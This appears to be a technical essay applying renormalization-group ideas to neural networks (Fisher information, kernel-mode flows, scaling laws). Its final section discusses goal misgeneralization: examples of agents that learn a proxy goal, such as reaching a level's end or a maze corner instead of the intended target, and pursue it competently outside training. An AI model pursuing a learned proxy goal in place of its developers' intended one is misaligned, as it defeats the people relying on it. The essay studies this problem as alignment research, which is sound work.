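They start from Bayesian inference, which gives every value of θ a credibility (the posterior) and updates it with each example. For large P, the posterior is proportional to e^(−P·D(θ)), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution of the data and the one that θ predicts. Near the true value θ*, D is about ½I(θ − θ*)², where

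I = E[(d log p(y|θ)/dθ)²]

is the Fisher information. It measures how strongly the predicted probabilities respond to a change in θ. The posterior is then a bell curve with standard deviation 1/√(PI). For a fair coin I = 4, so the standard deviation is 0.05 after 100 flips and 0.005 after 10,000. The value 0.52 has 92% of the credibility of 0.5 in the first case and 0.03% in the second.

In a network, θ is a long list of weights and I is a matrix. Directions in weight space with large eigenvalues are called "stiff" because a few examples are enough to determine them, while those with small eigenvalues are called "sloppy". If one direction has a Fisher eigenvalue 10,000 times smaller than another, it takes 10,000 times as many examples to determine that direction with the same precision.

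Coarse-graining here means discarding data. The fine end of the axis (the UV) is the model that unlimited data would give, and the coarse end (the IR) is a vague model based on few examples. As the number of examples P falls, the posterior widens, and predictions average over a broader set of models. *The Inverse of Exact Renormalization Group Flows as Statistical Inference* (Berman and Klinger, 2022) matches this process, which is inference run backward, to a continuous form of renormalization in which probability spreads by diffusion. The Fisher information determines how fast it spreads in each direction.

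The formal match is easy to satisfy because it mainly requires total probability to stay constant. Berman and colleagues point out that ordinary diffusion also meets this condition, although it discards information indiscriminately. Their contribution is the ordering that the Fisher information provides. This ordering avoids the main obstacle to merging neurons, the need to define which weights are neighbours. They argue that for a physical system it reproduces the usual energy scale, because an experiment's maximum energy limits which theories it can distinguish.

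Berman and colleagues describe stiff and sloppy parameters as the counterparts of relevant and irrelevant ones. This is looser than the definition by growth rates, because discarding three-quarters of the data doubles the width of the posterior in every direction, stiff or sloppy. All directions therefore have the same exponent, and the Fisher eigenvalue determines only how soon each one becomes too uncertain to matter. Wilson's method also removes waves in a fixed order, but in that method "relevant" describes the couplings between the remaining waves.

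The derivation also assumes that θ has a single true value, which is usually false for networks. In a ReLU network, doubling the weights into a hidden unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the output unchanged. The Fisher information along this rescaling direction is zero, so the formula gives an infinite posterior width however much data there is. The prior then determines the posterior in that direction.

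### Deleting weights with little Fisher information

Berman and colleagues tested the ordering on an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Their network used 15,680 weights to compress images of handwritten digits from 784 pixels to 20 numbers. After training, they calculated the Fisher information of each of these weights and deleted those below a threshold, which they raised in steps. For comparison, they deleted the same number of weights either at random or by smallest absolute value.

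The network still reconstructed the digits well after losing more than half of these weights. The Fisher values had a large gap near 0.1. Deleting the weights below the gap hardly changed the reconstruction error, and in that range this method did better than either alternative. When deletion continued past the gap, the error rose quickly and soon exceeded the error from deleting the smallest weights. Berman and colleagues interpret the gap as the boundary between irrelevant and relevant parameters.

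The result supports the Fisher information as a measure of which weights the network can lose. It is weaker evidence for a flow as the amount of data changes, because the experiment used one network trained on the full dataset and never reduced the dataset. Some deletions were also bound to be harmless, since the corner pixels of these images are almost always black and the weights attached to them transmit almost nothing. The method evaluates each weight separately, so it can miss a combination of weights that has no effect even though each weight does. It also deletes weights without adjusting the others to compensate.

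A more direct test would train the same network on 500, 5,000 and 50,000 images. If the amount of data works as a scale, the directions that the smaller datasets leave undetermined should be those with the lowest Fisher information in the run on 50,000 images.

### From weights to kernel modes

For a network with a fixed kernel, the Fisher information leads directly to the kernel's eigenvalues. One can write the output as

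f(x) = Σₖ wₖ√λₖ ψₖ(x),

where ψₖ are the kernel modes, scaled so that their average square is 1, and each wₖ has variance 1 before training. If the training targets contain noise of variance κ, one example carries Fisher information λₖ/κ about wₖ. After P examples, the data constrain wₖ more tightly than the starting assumption does if Pλₖ/κ is greater than 1, or in other words if λₖ exceeds κ/P.

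The same threshold appears in the prediction. Write fₖ = wₖ√λₖ for the network's coefficient along mode k and yₖ for the target's. The most credible fₖ minimizes

fₖ²/(2λₖ) + (P/2κ)(fₖ − yₖ)².

The first term penalizes outputs that a random network would be unlikely to produce, and the second penalizes errors on the data. Setting the derivative to zero gives

fₖ = yₖ λₖ/(λₖ + κ/P).

The fraction is the learned share of mode k. It is close to 1 for large eigenvalues and close to 0 for small ones, so κ/P acts as a cutoff, much as 1/(ηt) does when training time is the scale. Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025), in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, use this formula with eigenvalues that follow a power law, λₖ = k^(−1−α). (One sentence in their paper swaps the learned and unlearned modes, but their formula and later calculations agree with the description here.) The learned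 share is then one half at

k_P = (P/κ)^(1/(1+α)).

The table shows the learned share for α = 1, so that λₖ = k^(−2), and κ = 1.

| Examples P | k_P | Share at k = 10 | Share at k = 100 | Share at k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.5 |

Multiplying the data by 100 raises k_P by a factor of ten. The learned share depends only on k/k_P, so the transition from learned to unlearned modes keeps its shape as the dataset grows, just as it does as training time increases.

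### Removed modes become noise

The formula treats the modes as independent, which is accurate when P and κ are both large. With less noise, the modes affect one another because a finite set of inputs cannot separate them perfectly. In *Wilsonian Renormalization of Neural Network Gaussian Processes*, Jefferson, Howard and colleagues (2024) calculate how the unlearnable modes affect the learnable ones. They treat the modes with small eigenvalues as the fine-detail end (the UV) and the modes that the network can learn as the coarse end (the IR).

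They average over all possible datasets of about P examples and then remove modes in thin groups, starting with the smallest eigenvalues. An unlearnable mode adds a contribution with mean zero and variance λₖ to the output at each training input. If these contributions are nearly independent from one input to the next, the remaining modes cannot distinguish them from noise in the targets. Each removal therefore increases the noise:

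κ → κ + Σ λₖ,

where the sum runs over the removed modes. Jefferson and colleagues also argue that the part of the target lying along the removed modes does not affect the average prediction for the others. The whole effect of the removed modes is then one change to one coupling. The procedure stops at the first learnable mode, where λₖ equals κ/P with the updated value of κ.

The correction is small for noisy data but essential for clean data. With λₖ = k^(−2), the λ values of the modes above k add up to about 1/k, so the stopping point satisfies κk² + k = P. For P = 10,000, this gives the following values.

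| Original noise κ | k_P without the correction | k_P with the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 99.5 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 951 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 6,180 |
| 0 | no limit | 10,000 |

With the correction, the number of learnable modes is proportional to the number of examples, whereas without it a network could learn infinitely many modes from 10,000 noise-free examples. The correction also changes how quickly the error falls. If the squared target coefficients follow the same power law as the eigenvalues, the error falls as P^(−α/(1+α)) with fixed noise and as P^(−α) without noise. For α = 1, ten times as much data divides the error by 3.2 with fixed noise and by 10 without noise. An earlier derivation by another method gives the same noise-free exponent, although Jefferson and colleagues note that their approximation is at the edge of its validity in the noise-free case.

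The single noise coupling is valid only if the removed modes are statistically independent of the remaining ones. In general they are only uncorrelated. A removed mode might vary strongly at some inputs and weakly at others, in a pattern that follows the remaining modes. The extra noise then depends on the input, so the description needs a noise level for every input instead of one number, and training effectively gives some inputs more weight than others. Jefferson and colleagues calculate this effect for data with many dimensions, where they expect the departure from independence to be small. They also find that the target can shift.

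Removing modes preserves predictions, unlike discarding examples. In the example with κ = 1 and P = 10,000, removing all modes above 100 and adjusting κ leaves the learned share at k = 10 at 0.99, while cutting the dataset to 100 examples lowers it to 0.5. Jefferson and colleagues make a related criticism of the work on backward inference. Its flow ends at an untrained network, so only what the network could not learn from the data remains at the end. They add that, to their knowledge, this line of work has not yet produced analytical predictions of how well networks generalize.

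Berman and colleagues use the amount of data as the scale axis. Jefferson and colleagues use the kernel eigenvalue instead, and the amount of data, P, only determines where the flow stops. This second approach fits the view of Greenspan and colleagues that dataset size is a control parameter.

### Adding a rescaling step

Neither approach rescales what is left after each step, so neither assigns different growth rates to different couplings. Peraza Coppola and colleagues add this step. They consider very wide networks trained with random noise and a penalty on large weights, so that training settles into a probability distribution over outputs proportional to e^(−S), with

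S = ½ Σₖ fₖ²/λₖ + (P/2κ) Σₖ (fₖ − yₖ)² + Pu [Σₖ (fₖ − yₖ)²]².

The first two terms are the same as in the previous calculation. The third is a quartic interaction of strength u, which represents an extra penalty on large errors or, with some changes, the effect of finite width. The target coefficients also follow a power law, yₖ² = k^(−1−β).

One step removes the modes between M/b and the highest mode, M, then relabels each remaining mode k as bk, so that the highest mode is M again. Each relabelled mode has an eigenvalue b^(1+α) times that of the mode that originally had its label. Rescaling the outputs to restore the first term to its old form multiplies the coupling P/κ in the second term by b^(1+α). For α = 1 and b = 10, P/κ rises from 10,000 to 1,000,000, and k_P moves from 100 to 1,000 in the new labels.

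The fixed point is P/κ = 0 and u = 0, which describes an infinitely wide network that has not seen any data. The amount of data is a relevant perturbation of this fixed point, with exponent 1 + α. The eigenvalue spectrum must be a power law, because any other shape would change form under relabelling. Peraza Coppola and colleagues choose β = 1 + α for their simplest case, in which the target scales with the outputs. Other values of β require an additional coupling for the overall size of the fluctuations.

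Under rescaling alone, u grows as b^(2β), but not all of its effects grow this fast. Each squared error in the quartic term uses the same mode twice. Effects from the average errors grow at the full rate, while effects from random fluctuations can lose a factor of b, because fluctuations in different modes are independent and contribute only when the two modes coincide. Peraza Coppola and colleagues therefore replace the single exponent, or scaling dimension, with a scaling interval, which in the simplest case runs from 2β − 1 to 2β. For α = 1 this is 3 to 4, so removing the upper half of the modes multiplies the effects of u by between 8 and 16.

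An interaction is strictly relevant if its whole interval of exponents is above zero and strictly irrelevant if the whole interval is below zero. The interval's width depends on the interaction. A sixth-order term built from three squared errors has an interval of width 2, while a term that never repeats a mode has a single exponent. In the simplest case, any interaction without explicit negative powers of k is strictly relevant.

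Removing modes also changes the couplings directly. Writing r for the rescaled value of P/κ, the full flow in the simplest case is

b dr/db = (1 + α)r + 4MPu(d² + c/b),

b du/db = 2βu − 2MPu²(cd² + c²/b),

where d is the average error and c the variance of the mode at the cutoff. In each equation the first term comes from rescaling and the second from removing modes. A positive u increases r, which has the same effect on the remaining modes as less noise or more data. The second equation limits the growth of u, but for small u the limit is too weak to matter.

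The factors of 1/b make the flow depend on how many modes have already been removed. For an ordinary magnet with a quartic term, the flow equations depend only on the couplings, and in three dimensions they have a second fixed point with u above zero. Peraza Coppola and colleagues find no such point here, only boundaries between regions of growth and decline, which move as the flow proceeds. Their equations omit a sixth-order coupling that the removal step generates.

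### Why a growing coupling can matter less

The coupling u grows towards the learnable modes, yet a larger dataset makes it less important. This is because the flow stops at the learnability threshold, after a total rescaling of

b_P = M/k_P = M(P/κ)^(−1/(1+α)).

More data raise k_P, so there are fewer unlearnable modes to remove and u has less room to grow. Take α = 1, β = 2, κ = 1 and M = 10,000. With 10,000 examples the flow stops at b_P = 100, and the effects of u have grown by a factor of between 10⁶ and 10⁸. With a million examples it stops at b_P = 10, and they have grown by between 10³ and 10⁴. The quartic term also contains an explicit factor of P, which is 100 times larger in the second case. Overall, the larger dataset makes the interaction between 10 and 100 times weaker at the threshold. (The starting value of u has to be tiny in both cases for the approximation to hold.)

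Peraza Coppola and colleagues describe u as relevant towards the coarse end (the IR, where eigenvalues are large) and irrelevant towards the fine end (the UV, where they are small). This leads to a form of universality in which two networks with different values of u can behave differently on a small dataset, but both approach the Gaussian process prediction as P increases. The exponent alone is not enough to show this, because it gives the growth per step but not the number of steps before the flow stops.

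They tested the theory on simulated learning dynamics with α = 0.2, β = 0.3 and u = 0.05. The average error in each mode and the variance were both closer to the renormalized prediction than to the Gaussian prediction or a standard first-order correction. The remaining discrepancies were largest near the learnability threshold, where fluctuations are strong and the prediction leaves out part of the interaction. They also used the flow to adjust the settings of a network trained on half as much data, a form of hyperparameter transfer.

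For larger datasets, Peraza Coppola and colleagues compared a numerical solution of the flow equations with an approximate formula for the error. The two agreed above about a million examples. Both come from the same equations, so their agreement tests the approximation but not the theory. According to the formula, the slowest-fading correction to the Gaussian prediction shrinks, relative to the leading term, as P^(−α/(1+α)). For α = 0.2 that is P^(−1/6), so reducing the relative correction by a factor of ten takes a million times as much data. They therefore warn that deviations from the Gaussian limit may be significant at any realistic dataset size.

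The tests also have a limited connection to real networks. In the finite-width example that the paper derives, a linear network with one hidden layer, u is negative. The simulations use a positive u, which represents an added penalty on large errors. The theory assumes strong noise and gives the same error on training data as on new data, so it cannot distinguish generalization from memorization. It also orders everything by the modes of a fixed kernel, so it can treat feature learning only as a small correction, through the quartic term.

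### Fewer examples or coarser examples

Reducing the number of examples is different from reducing the detail within each one. Greenspan and colleagues list the granularity of the data as a separate candidate for a scale. In text, one measure of granularity is context length, the amount of text a model sees at once. The topic and speaker stay the same over long stretches, while grammar and word meaning vary from one word to the next. The random hierarchy model is one formal model of this layered structure, in which each high-level feature can be written as any of several strings of lower-level features.

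A small synthetic dataset illustrates the difference. Each example is a row of eight spins generated by a tree. The root is +1 or −1 with equal probability and has two children, four grandchildren and eight great-grandchildren, which form the visible row. Every other spin copies its parent with 95% probability and otherwise takes the opposite value. The correlation between parent and child is therefore 0.9, and the correlation between two visible spins is 0.81^k, where k is the number of levels up to their closest common ancestor.

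For the simplest kernel, K(x, x′) = x·x′, the modes are the average of the whole row and the differences between neighbouring blocks. The table gives each mode's eigenvalue and its learned share for κ = 100.

| Mode | Eigenvalue | Share at P = 100 | Share at P = 1,000 | Share at P = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all eight spins | 5.25 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.998 |
| Left half minus right half | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
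| Difference between neighbouring pairs | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Difference between neighbouring spins | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.66 | 0.95 |

Kadanoff's blocking would replace each pair of neighbouring spins with its average, which removes the modes in the last row completely and leaves the others intact. A second blocking would remove the row above. Shrinking the dataset affects the modes in the same order but weakens all of them at once. In this dataset, the number of examples and the granularity within each example therefore give the same ordering of details from fine to coarse.

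A different rule for the tree reverses the agreement. Suppose a parent of +1 produces two equal children, either both +1 or both −1, and a parent of −1 produces two opposite children, in either order. The tree has the same shape, and multiplying each pair of siblings recovers their parent exactly. Three rounds of this blocking leave only the root, so the root is the coarsest variable in each example.

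But each visible spin is now an independent coin flip, and the root is the product of all eight. The kernel K(x, x′) = e^(x·x′/8), which can represent such products, has eigenvalues of about 0.13 for a single spin and 6 × 10⁻⁸ for the root. With κ = 1, the network needs about 8 examples to learn half of a target that equals one visible spin. If the target is the root, it needs about 16 million, even though there are only 256 possible inputs. Reducing the number of examples therefore removes the root first, whereas blocking removes it last.

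This is an extreme case, but Greenspan and colleagues make the same point about language models, where the hierarchy of features need not match the order of kernel modes. Context length and the number of examples can also limit learning independently. If a rule connects words 1,000 tokens apart, examples of 100 tokens cannot teach it directly, however many there are. Examples long enough to include both words can show the rule, but the network may still need a great many of them to learn it.

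## Do the four choices agree with one another?

Studies using three different axes classify the quartic coupling of a finite-width network differently. Roberts (2021), in *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?*, calls finite-width corrections relevant along depth because they grow as L/N. Halverson and colleagues call the coupling irrelevant when they raise the cutoff on the inputs. Peraza Coppola and colleagues find it relevant when they remove kernel modes, although its effect fades as the dataset grows.

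### One coupling, three verdicts

The table sets the three calculations side by side. The last column uses the simplest case, where β = 1 + α.

| | Adding layers | Raising the input cutoff Λ | Removing kernel modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a step removes | the weights and values of the previous layer | nothing (it admits larger inputs) | the modes with the smallest eigenvalues |
| What stays fixed | the width and the weight variances, tuned to criticality | the network and its output correlations | the form of the term for a random network |
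| Fixed point | infinite width, at criticality | Gaussian process, u = 0 | infinite width and no data |
| Raw coupling | grows for linear and ReLU units, falls for tanh | falls as Λ^−(d+4) | grows as b^(2β) |
| Effect relative to the Gaussian part | grows as L/N | stays constant | grows by between b^(2β−1) and b^(2β) |
| Published label | relevant | irrelevant | relevant |

The verdicts do not contradict one another, because the three operations do different things. Adding a layer produces a new network that computes a different function. Raising Λ does not change the network, only the units used to express the coupling. Removing modes does not change the network either, but gives a shorter description of what it has learned.

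In the ReLU network with ten layers of 1,000 units, doubling the depth raises V/K² from about 0.05 to 0.1. With two input coordinates, doubling Λ divides u by 64 but leaves V/K² at 0.05. The row for relative effects is therefore the better one to compare, and the coupling never shrinks in that row.

The three calculations also use the word "coupling" for different quantities. Roberts needs a separate number for every set of four inputs, since the correlation between four outputs depends on the inputs chosen. For 100 inputs that makes about 4.4 million numbers, compared with 5,050 for the pairs that define a Gaussian process. Halverson and colleagues use one constant instead. The coupling in the mode calculation multiplies the square of a trained network's total squared error, so it links every input to every other. A value of u measured in one of these settings therefore cannot be used in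 another's flow equation.

All three operations share the Gaussian process as a fixed point, so a network that starts with no interaction keeps none under any of them. Roberts describes infinite width as a generically unstable fixed point along depth. He considers the instability useful because a network must depart somewhat from the fixed point to learn representations. But he also wants L/N to stay below 1, because larger values make individual networks behave erratically.

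### Control parameters and scale axes

Greenspan and colleagues have a more basic objection to several of the proposed axes. They argue that width, dataset size, learning rate and the spread of the initial weights are control parameters, which determine the network's regime, such as one where the kernel stays nearly constant or one where the network learns features. On this view, training a wider network is closer to heating a magnet than to grouping its spins into blocks, as in renormalization.

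Their review distinguishes flows inside one model from flows across models. A flow inside a model starts from one trained network and drops the kernel modes with eigenvalues below a cutoff. Raising the cutoff gives successively coarser approximations to the same learned function. A flow across models moves through the space of hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training. In that space, the constant-kernel limit acts as a fixed point with a basin of attraction, and every network in the basin is nearly equivalent to a linear regression on fixed features after training.

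Removing modes, merging neurons and passing from one layer to the next all work within a single model, while comparing widths of 500 and 1,000, or datasets of different sizes, involves separate models. Training time is an intermediate case, since each checkpoint has different parameters but a single run connects them. Someone who wants to understand a particular network needs a flow that starts from that network. If a feature fades as width increases, that is a fact about a family of networks, and it may be little help in deciding which parts of the 500-unit network one can ignore.

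The basins are not cleanly separated, however, because one network can belong to two regimes at once. Greenspan and colleagues discuss work by Zhenfeng Tu, Santiago Aranguri and Arthur Jacot on two-layer linear networks, where some singular values evolve as they would with a constant kernel while others evolve through feature learning. It may therefore be more natural to assign regimes to individual directions than to whole models.

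They also think that a natural scale for networks, if one exists, is probably a combination of the scales researchers can currently track, rather than any single one. Different choices would usually give different flows, but some of those flows might still end in similar descriptions. They point to a precedent in the critical Ising model, which can be described equivalently in terms of spins or of particles called fermions. Smoothing the fermions is a local operation, while the same operation written in terms of spins links distant sites, yet both versions lead to the same universal behaviour. For networks this remains a hope, but researchers can check it in models simple enough to solve.

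### One list of modes, three cutoffs

In *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024) solve a model meant to explain why the loss of real networks falls as a power of training time, model size and dataset size. In the model, time, data and width all act on the same list of kernel modes, so one can ask how much of an increase in one would lower the loss as much as a given increase in another.

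The target is a weighted sum of kernel modes. A network of width N has no direct access to the modes and receives N random mixtures of them instead, which stand in for the slightly wrong features of a finite network. It then learns from P examples by gradient descent. If v is the list of remaining errors in the weights, one for each mode, it changes as

dv/dt = −η (AᵀA/N)(ΨᵀΨ/P) v.

The matrix A holds the random mixtures, and Ψ holds the value of every mode at every example. With unlimited width and data, the first bracket has no effect and the second multiplies mode k by λₖ, which gives the usual decay e^(−ηλₖt). Finite width limits the first bracket to at most N independent directions, and finite data limits the second to at most P, so errors outside those directions remain however long the network trains.

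The averaged solution shows how the limits combine. It is a function of frequency, and substituting 1/(ηt) for the frequency is a quick way to read off the behaviour around time t. Mode k then learns as though its eigenvalue were λₖR, where

R = (1 − n/P)(1 − n/N) and n = Σₖ λₖR/(λₖR + 1/(ηt)).

Each term in the sum lies between 0 and 1, so n is roughly the number of modes learned so far. Learning slows as n approaches P or N, and n cannot exceed the smaller of the two.

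The scaling laws follow from counting modes. Suppose λₖ = k^(−b) and mode k contributes k^(−a) to the squared size of the target. A network that has learned the first K modes has a remaining loss proportional to K^(−(a−1)). K is about (ηt)^(1/b) when training time is the limit, about P when data are, and about N when width is. The loss therefore falls as t^(−(a−1)/b), P^(−(a−1)) or N^(−(a−1)), which matches the results of Bordelon and colleagues. For very smooth targets, where a − 1 exceeds 2b, the exponents for data and width stop at 2b because small errors in the early modes dominate the loss. Of the three resources, only training time reduces those errors exponentially.

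The data cutoff here is P, whereas Peraza Coppola and colleagues' cutoff is (P/κ)^(1/(1+α)). They differ because the simpler model here leaves out κ, the penalty or training noise. When λₖ = k^(−2), the noise correction of Jefferson and colleagues connects the two results by moving the cutoff from about √(P/κ) to P as κ falls to zero.

As an example, take λₖ = k^(−2), ηt = 10,000, a million examples with κ = 1, and a width of 500.

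| Resource | Rule | Cutoff mode | Value needed for a cutoff of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time, ηt = 10,000 | √(ηt) | 100 | ηt = 1,000,000 |
| Width, N = 500 | N | 500 | N = 1,000 |
| Data, P/κ = 1,000,000 | √(P/κ) | 1,000 | already there |

The lowest cutoff sets the limit, and here that is the training-time cutoff. The network has learned roughly the first 100 modes, so doubling its width or its dataset would help very little. Training 25 times as long would raise the time cutoff to 500, and after that width would be the limit. We can also use the table to convert between width, data and training time. A width of 100, or a dataset with P/κ = 10,000, would hide roughly the same modes as stopping at ηt = 10,000.

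These cutoffs are blurred, and they interact. In the example, the equations give R = 0.73, which lowers the time cutoff from 100 to about 86, so the width slows learning a little even before it becomes the limit. With unlimited time and data, a network of width 500 learns half of mode 320 or so, and the partly learned modes beyond that make up the rest of the count.

The exchange rate also suggests how to divide computation between width and training time. Training takes computation proportional to Nt, and raising one cutoff far beyond the other wastes some of it, so t should grow as N^b. With b = 2, a thousand times as much computation should go into a network ten times as wide, trained for a hundred times as many steps. Bordelon and colleagues say this kind of asymmetry is consistent with recent observations.

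The control-parameter objection holds only partly in this model. N, P and t are settings, and the scale axis is the list of modes ordered by eigenvalue, but each setting selects a position on that axis. Comparing networks of different widths therefore gives nearly the same ordering of detail as truncating a single network, so flows across models differ less from flows inside one model than they seem to. They still differ, because a narrow network loses random mixtures of modes instead of a block at the end of the list, and a smaller dataset weakens the modes that the network keeps.

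A growth rate measured along width also depends on the stage of training. Early in training n is small, so the effect of finite width is proportional to n/N and falls as 1/N for every task. Late in training it falls as N^(−(a−1)), with an exponent that depends on the task. Two researchers could therefore measure the same networks at different stages and correctly report different exponents. Averaging the outputs of several narrow networks reduces the randomness of the mixtures but helps less than making one network larger.

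### Where the conversion fails

The exchange rates depend on the list of modes staying fixed, but feature learning changes it. Drawing on work by Noa Rubin and colleagues, Greenspan and colleagues distinguish kernel rescaling, in which training changes the kernel's overall size, from kernel adaptation, in which training changes the kernel in particular directions that depend on the data.

Rescaling the eigenvalues changes how the cutoffs convert into one another but keeps the same list of modes. If every eigenvalue in the example doubled, the time cutoff would move from 100 to 141 and the data cutoff from 1,000 to 1,414, while the width cutoff would stay at 500. Adaptation is a more serious problem because it can mix the modes. When it does, a cutoff in the old list has no exact counterpart in the new one.

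Feature learning changes how fast the loss falls with training time t, even when one can still follow the modes. *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) calculates the change for unlimited width and data. If the loss falls as t^(−q) with a fixed kernel, and q is below 1, it falls as t^(−2q/(1+q)) when the network learns features. For q = 1/2 the new exponent is 2/3, so dividing the loss by ten takes about 32 times as many steps instead of 100 times.

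With b = 2 and q = 1/2, the same mode count gives a time cutoff of (ηt)^(2/3), ignoring constant factors. For ηt = 10,000 that is about 460 instead of 100, close to the width of 500. A researcher who assumed a fixed kernel would conclude that the network needed more training, when widening it might be about as urgent.

Experiments support the same conclusion. Bordelon and colleagues found that networks that learn features can follow steeper power laws than those of their fixed-kernel model. When they trained transformers on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text without repetition, wider models always did better. On a subset of 5 million tokens, wider models sometimes did worse because they could overfit. The simple rule that the lowest cutoff sets the loss doesn't account for this, because under that rule extra width at worst has no effect.

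Peraza Coppola and colleagues report a related limit. Their Gaussian fixed point becomes unstable when β is negative, that is, when the target's coefficients fall off very slowly. They connect this with a study of two-layer linear networks, in which feature learning changes the time exponent for the same kind of target. The two approaches therefore appear to fail for the same kind of target, which is mild evidence that they describe the same thing where they work.

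Depth does not appear in the conversion, because the model of Bordelon and colleagues has no layers to count. In the infinite-width limit, depth matters only through the kernel, and adding a layer changes the kernel's eigenvalues instead of cutting off the list of them. For inputs on a circle and a kernel that depends only on angle, the modes are the same waves at every depth, and an extra layer changes only their eigenvalues. For less symmetric inputs, the modes can change too.

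Matching losses could give a conversion rate between depth and data, but it would not show what detail a shallower network lacks. Liu and colleagues found that the depth-dependent part of a language model's loss falls roughly as L^(−1.2), where L is the number of layers, so one could ask how much extra data gives the same improvement as doubling L. However, two networks with equal losses need not be missing the same modes.

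### Pairs of networks on one flow

Changing several settings together can avoid part of the control-parameter objection. Engineers often tune settings such as the learning rate on a small model and then carry them over to a large one. This practice, called hyperparameter transfer, needs a rule for how the settings should change with size. Peraza Coppola and colleagues propose deriving the rule from a renormalization flow. If removing the finest modes from a large system gives the same description as a small system, the two lie on the same trajectory and should behave alike on the modes they share.

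They tested this on dataset size, with three simulated systems:

- The first had 1,000 examples, κ of about 3.98 and u = 0.05.
- The second had 500 examples and the same κ and u. Its errors were larger, after allowing for the difference in dataset size.
- The third also had 500 examples, but with κ and u adjusted. To find the new values, they ran the flow equations until half the modes were gone and then undid the rescaling. Its average errors matched those of the first system on the 500 modes they had in common.

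Much of this adjustment needs no renormalization. The data enter the theory through P/κ and Pu, so halving P, halving κ to 1.99 and doubling u to 0.1 together leave both combinations unchanged. The flow equations add a correction for the removed modes, which makes κ and u somewhat smaller than these values. The published comparison is with the unadjusted system. A comparison with the system adjusted by rescaling alone would show how much the correction contributes.

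The experiment shows that a flow across models would require changing several quantities together. Changing P alone moved the system off the trajectory, while changing P, κ and u together kept it on. This fits the suspicion of Greenspan and colleagues that a natural scale would combine several quantities, and it suggests that a single hyperparameter can be just one component of the flow's direction.

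Peraza Coppola and colleagues would like to extend the method to width and depth. They would work out how a change in width affects every other coupling, then adjust weight decay, the learning rate and κ to cancel the effect at the coarse end. If that is possible, extra width is an irrelevant or marginal perturbation. They assume that the best settings for a small dataset remain best for a large one, which they consider plausible because scaling laws are so regular, but their simulations vary only the amount of data.

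### Does learning run towards fine or coarse detail?

Even researchers who agree on an axis can disagree about its direction. An early roadmap for Greenspan and colleagues' agenda described learning as a flow from coarse to fine, in which a network begins with a simple description of its data and training adds structure that helps it handle new inputs. One reader objected that the flow should go from fine to coarse, because a network turns a detailed input into a short label and generalizes by discarding noise irrelevant to that label.

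According to the reply to this objection, training adds detail and so runs towards the fine end (the UV), while inference, the computation that a trained network performs on one input, removes detail and runs towards the coarse end (the IR). The reply also allowed another reading of inference, in which each layer refines the features and makes them more structured.

Most of this disagreement goes away once we specify which object is changing. Training changes a function defined on all possible inputs, and a late checkpoint may separate dog breeds that an early one confused. During inference, the representation of a single photograph changes from layer to layer, and by the last layer it may retain little besides the name of the breed. Both can be true of the same network. The refinement reading is still a real alternative, because it reverses the direction for the same object, the representation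 of a single input. Settling that question would require measuring what successive layers discard, and the small, similar updates that Liu and colleagues found in middle layers do not clearly favour either side.

The literature on data contains a similar reversal. Jefferson and colleagues take the coarse end to be the set of learnable modes, while Berman and colleagues take it to be an untrained network. Greenspan and colleagues describe these as complementary uses of renormalization. Both procedures lose the modes with small eigenvalues first, so they remove detail in the same order but stop at different points.

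Direction matters because reversing it swaps "relevant" and "irrelevant", as it did for the quartic coupling when the input cutoff fell or the dataset grew.

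## What would it mean for a learned objective to be relevant?

None of the couplings discussed so far describes a goal, so asking whether a learned objective is relevant requires a number that measures how strongly a network favours one goal over another. This number matters most when both goals would give the same training loss.

### Two goals that agree in training

Developers can train a network on exactly the objective they want and still get a system that pursues a different one. Preventing this is the inner alignment problem. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example of a game-playing agent that should learn to collect a coin. During training, collecting the coin usually coincides with reaching the end of the level, and the agent learns to go to the end. The mistake becomes visible only when the coin is somewhere else and the agent, still playing skilfully,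 heads for the end of the level anyway. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) give a formal version in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a training environment is ambiguous between two goals if both have the same optimal policies throughout training. Friedl and colleagues prove that if a training method may return any agent that performs optimally in such an environment, it may return one that competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations.

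Training can fail to separate two goals even when they sometimes disagree. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) describes a mouse that searches mazes for cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner. The intended goal is to reach the cheese, and reaching the corner is a proxy that differs from it only in mazes where the cheese is elsewhere. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the average reward of a mouse that always goes to the corner falls short of the best possible by at most the fraction of such mazes. If that fraction is 0.1% and training accepts any policy within 1% of the best possible reward, it will accept the corner-seeking mouse.

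Both results show that an agent can learn the wrong goal, but not how likely this is. Friedl and colleagues assume a training method that does not favour any agent over an equally good one, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately leave out any tendency of training to favour some solutions. Real training has such tendencies, and a renormalization theory of objectives would have to describe them.

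### A coupling for the difference

Suppose the intended goal gives each outcome a score R₁ and the proxy gives it a score R₂. A single number g can then interpolate between them:

R_g = ½(R₁ + R₂) + (g/2)(R₁ − R₂).

The coupling of interest is g, the weight on the difference between the intended goal and the proxy. The learned objective is the intended goal at g = 1 and the proxy at g = −1. To test whether g is relevant, one would coarse-grain networks with slightly different values of g and check whether those values move apart, which would make g relevant, or together.

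A network might learn a third goal outside this family, so each alternative goal needs its own coupling. Ambiguity depends on optimal policies, not scores. If R₂ is twice R₁, the scores differ, but g has no effect on behaviour. A useful g therefore requires at least one situation in which the two goals have different optimal actions.

### Two things "relevant" can mean

A relevant variable survives coarse-graining, and small differences in it grow. These two properties have opposite consequences for someone who wants to know a network's goal.

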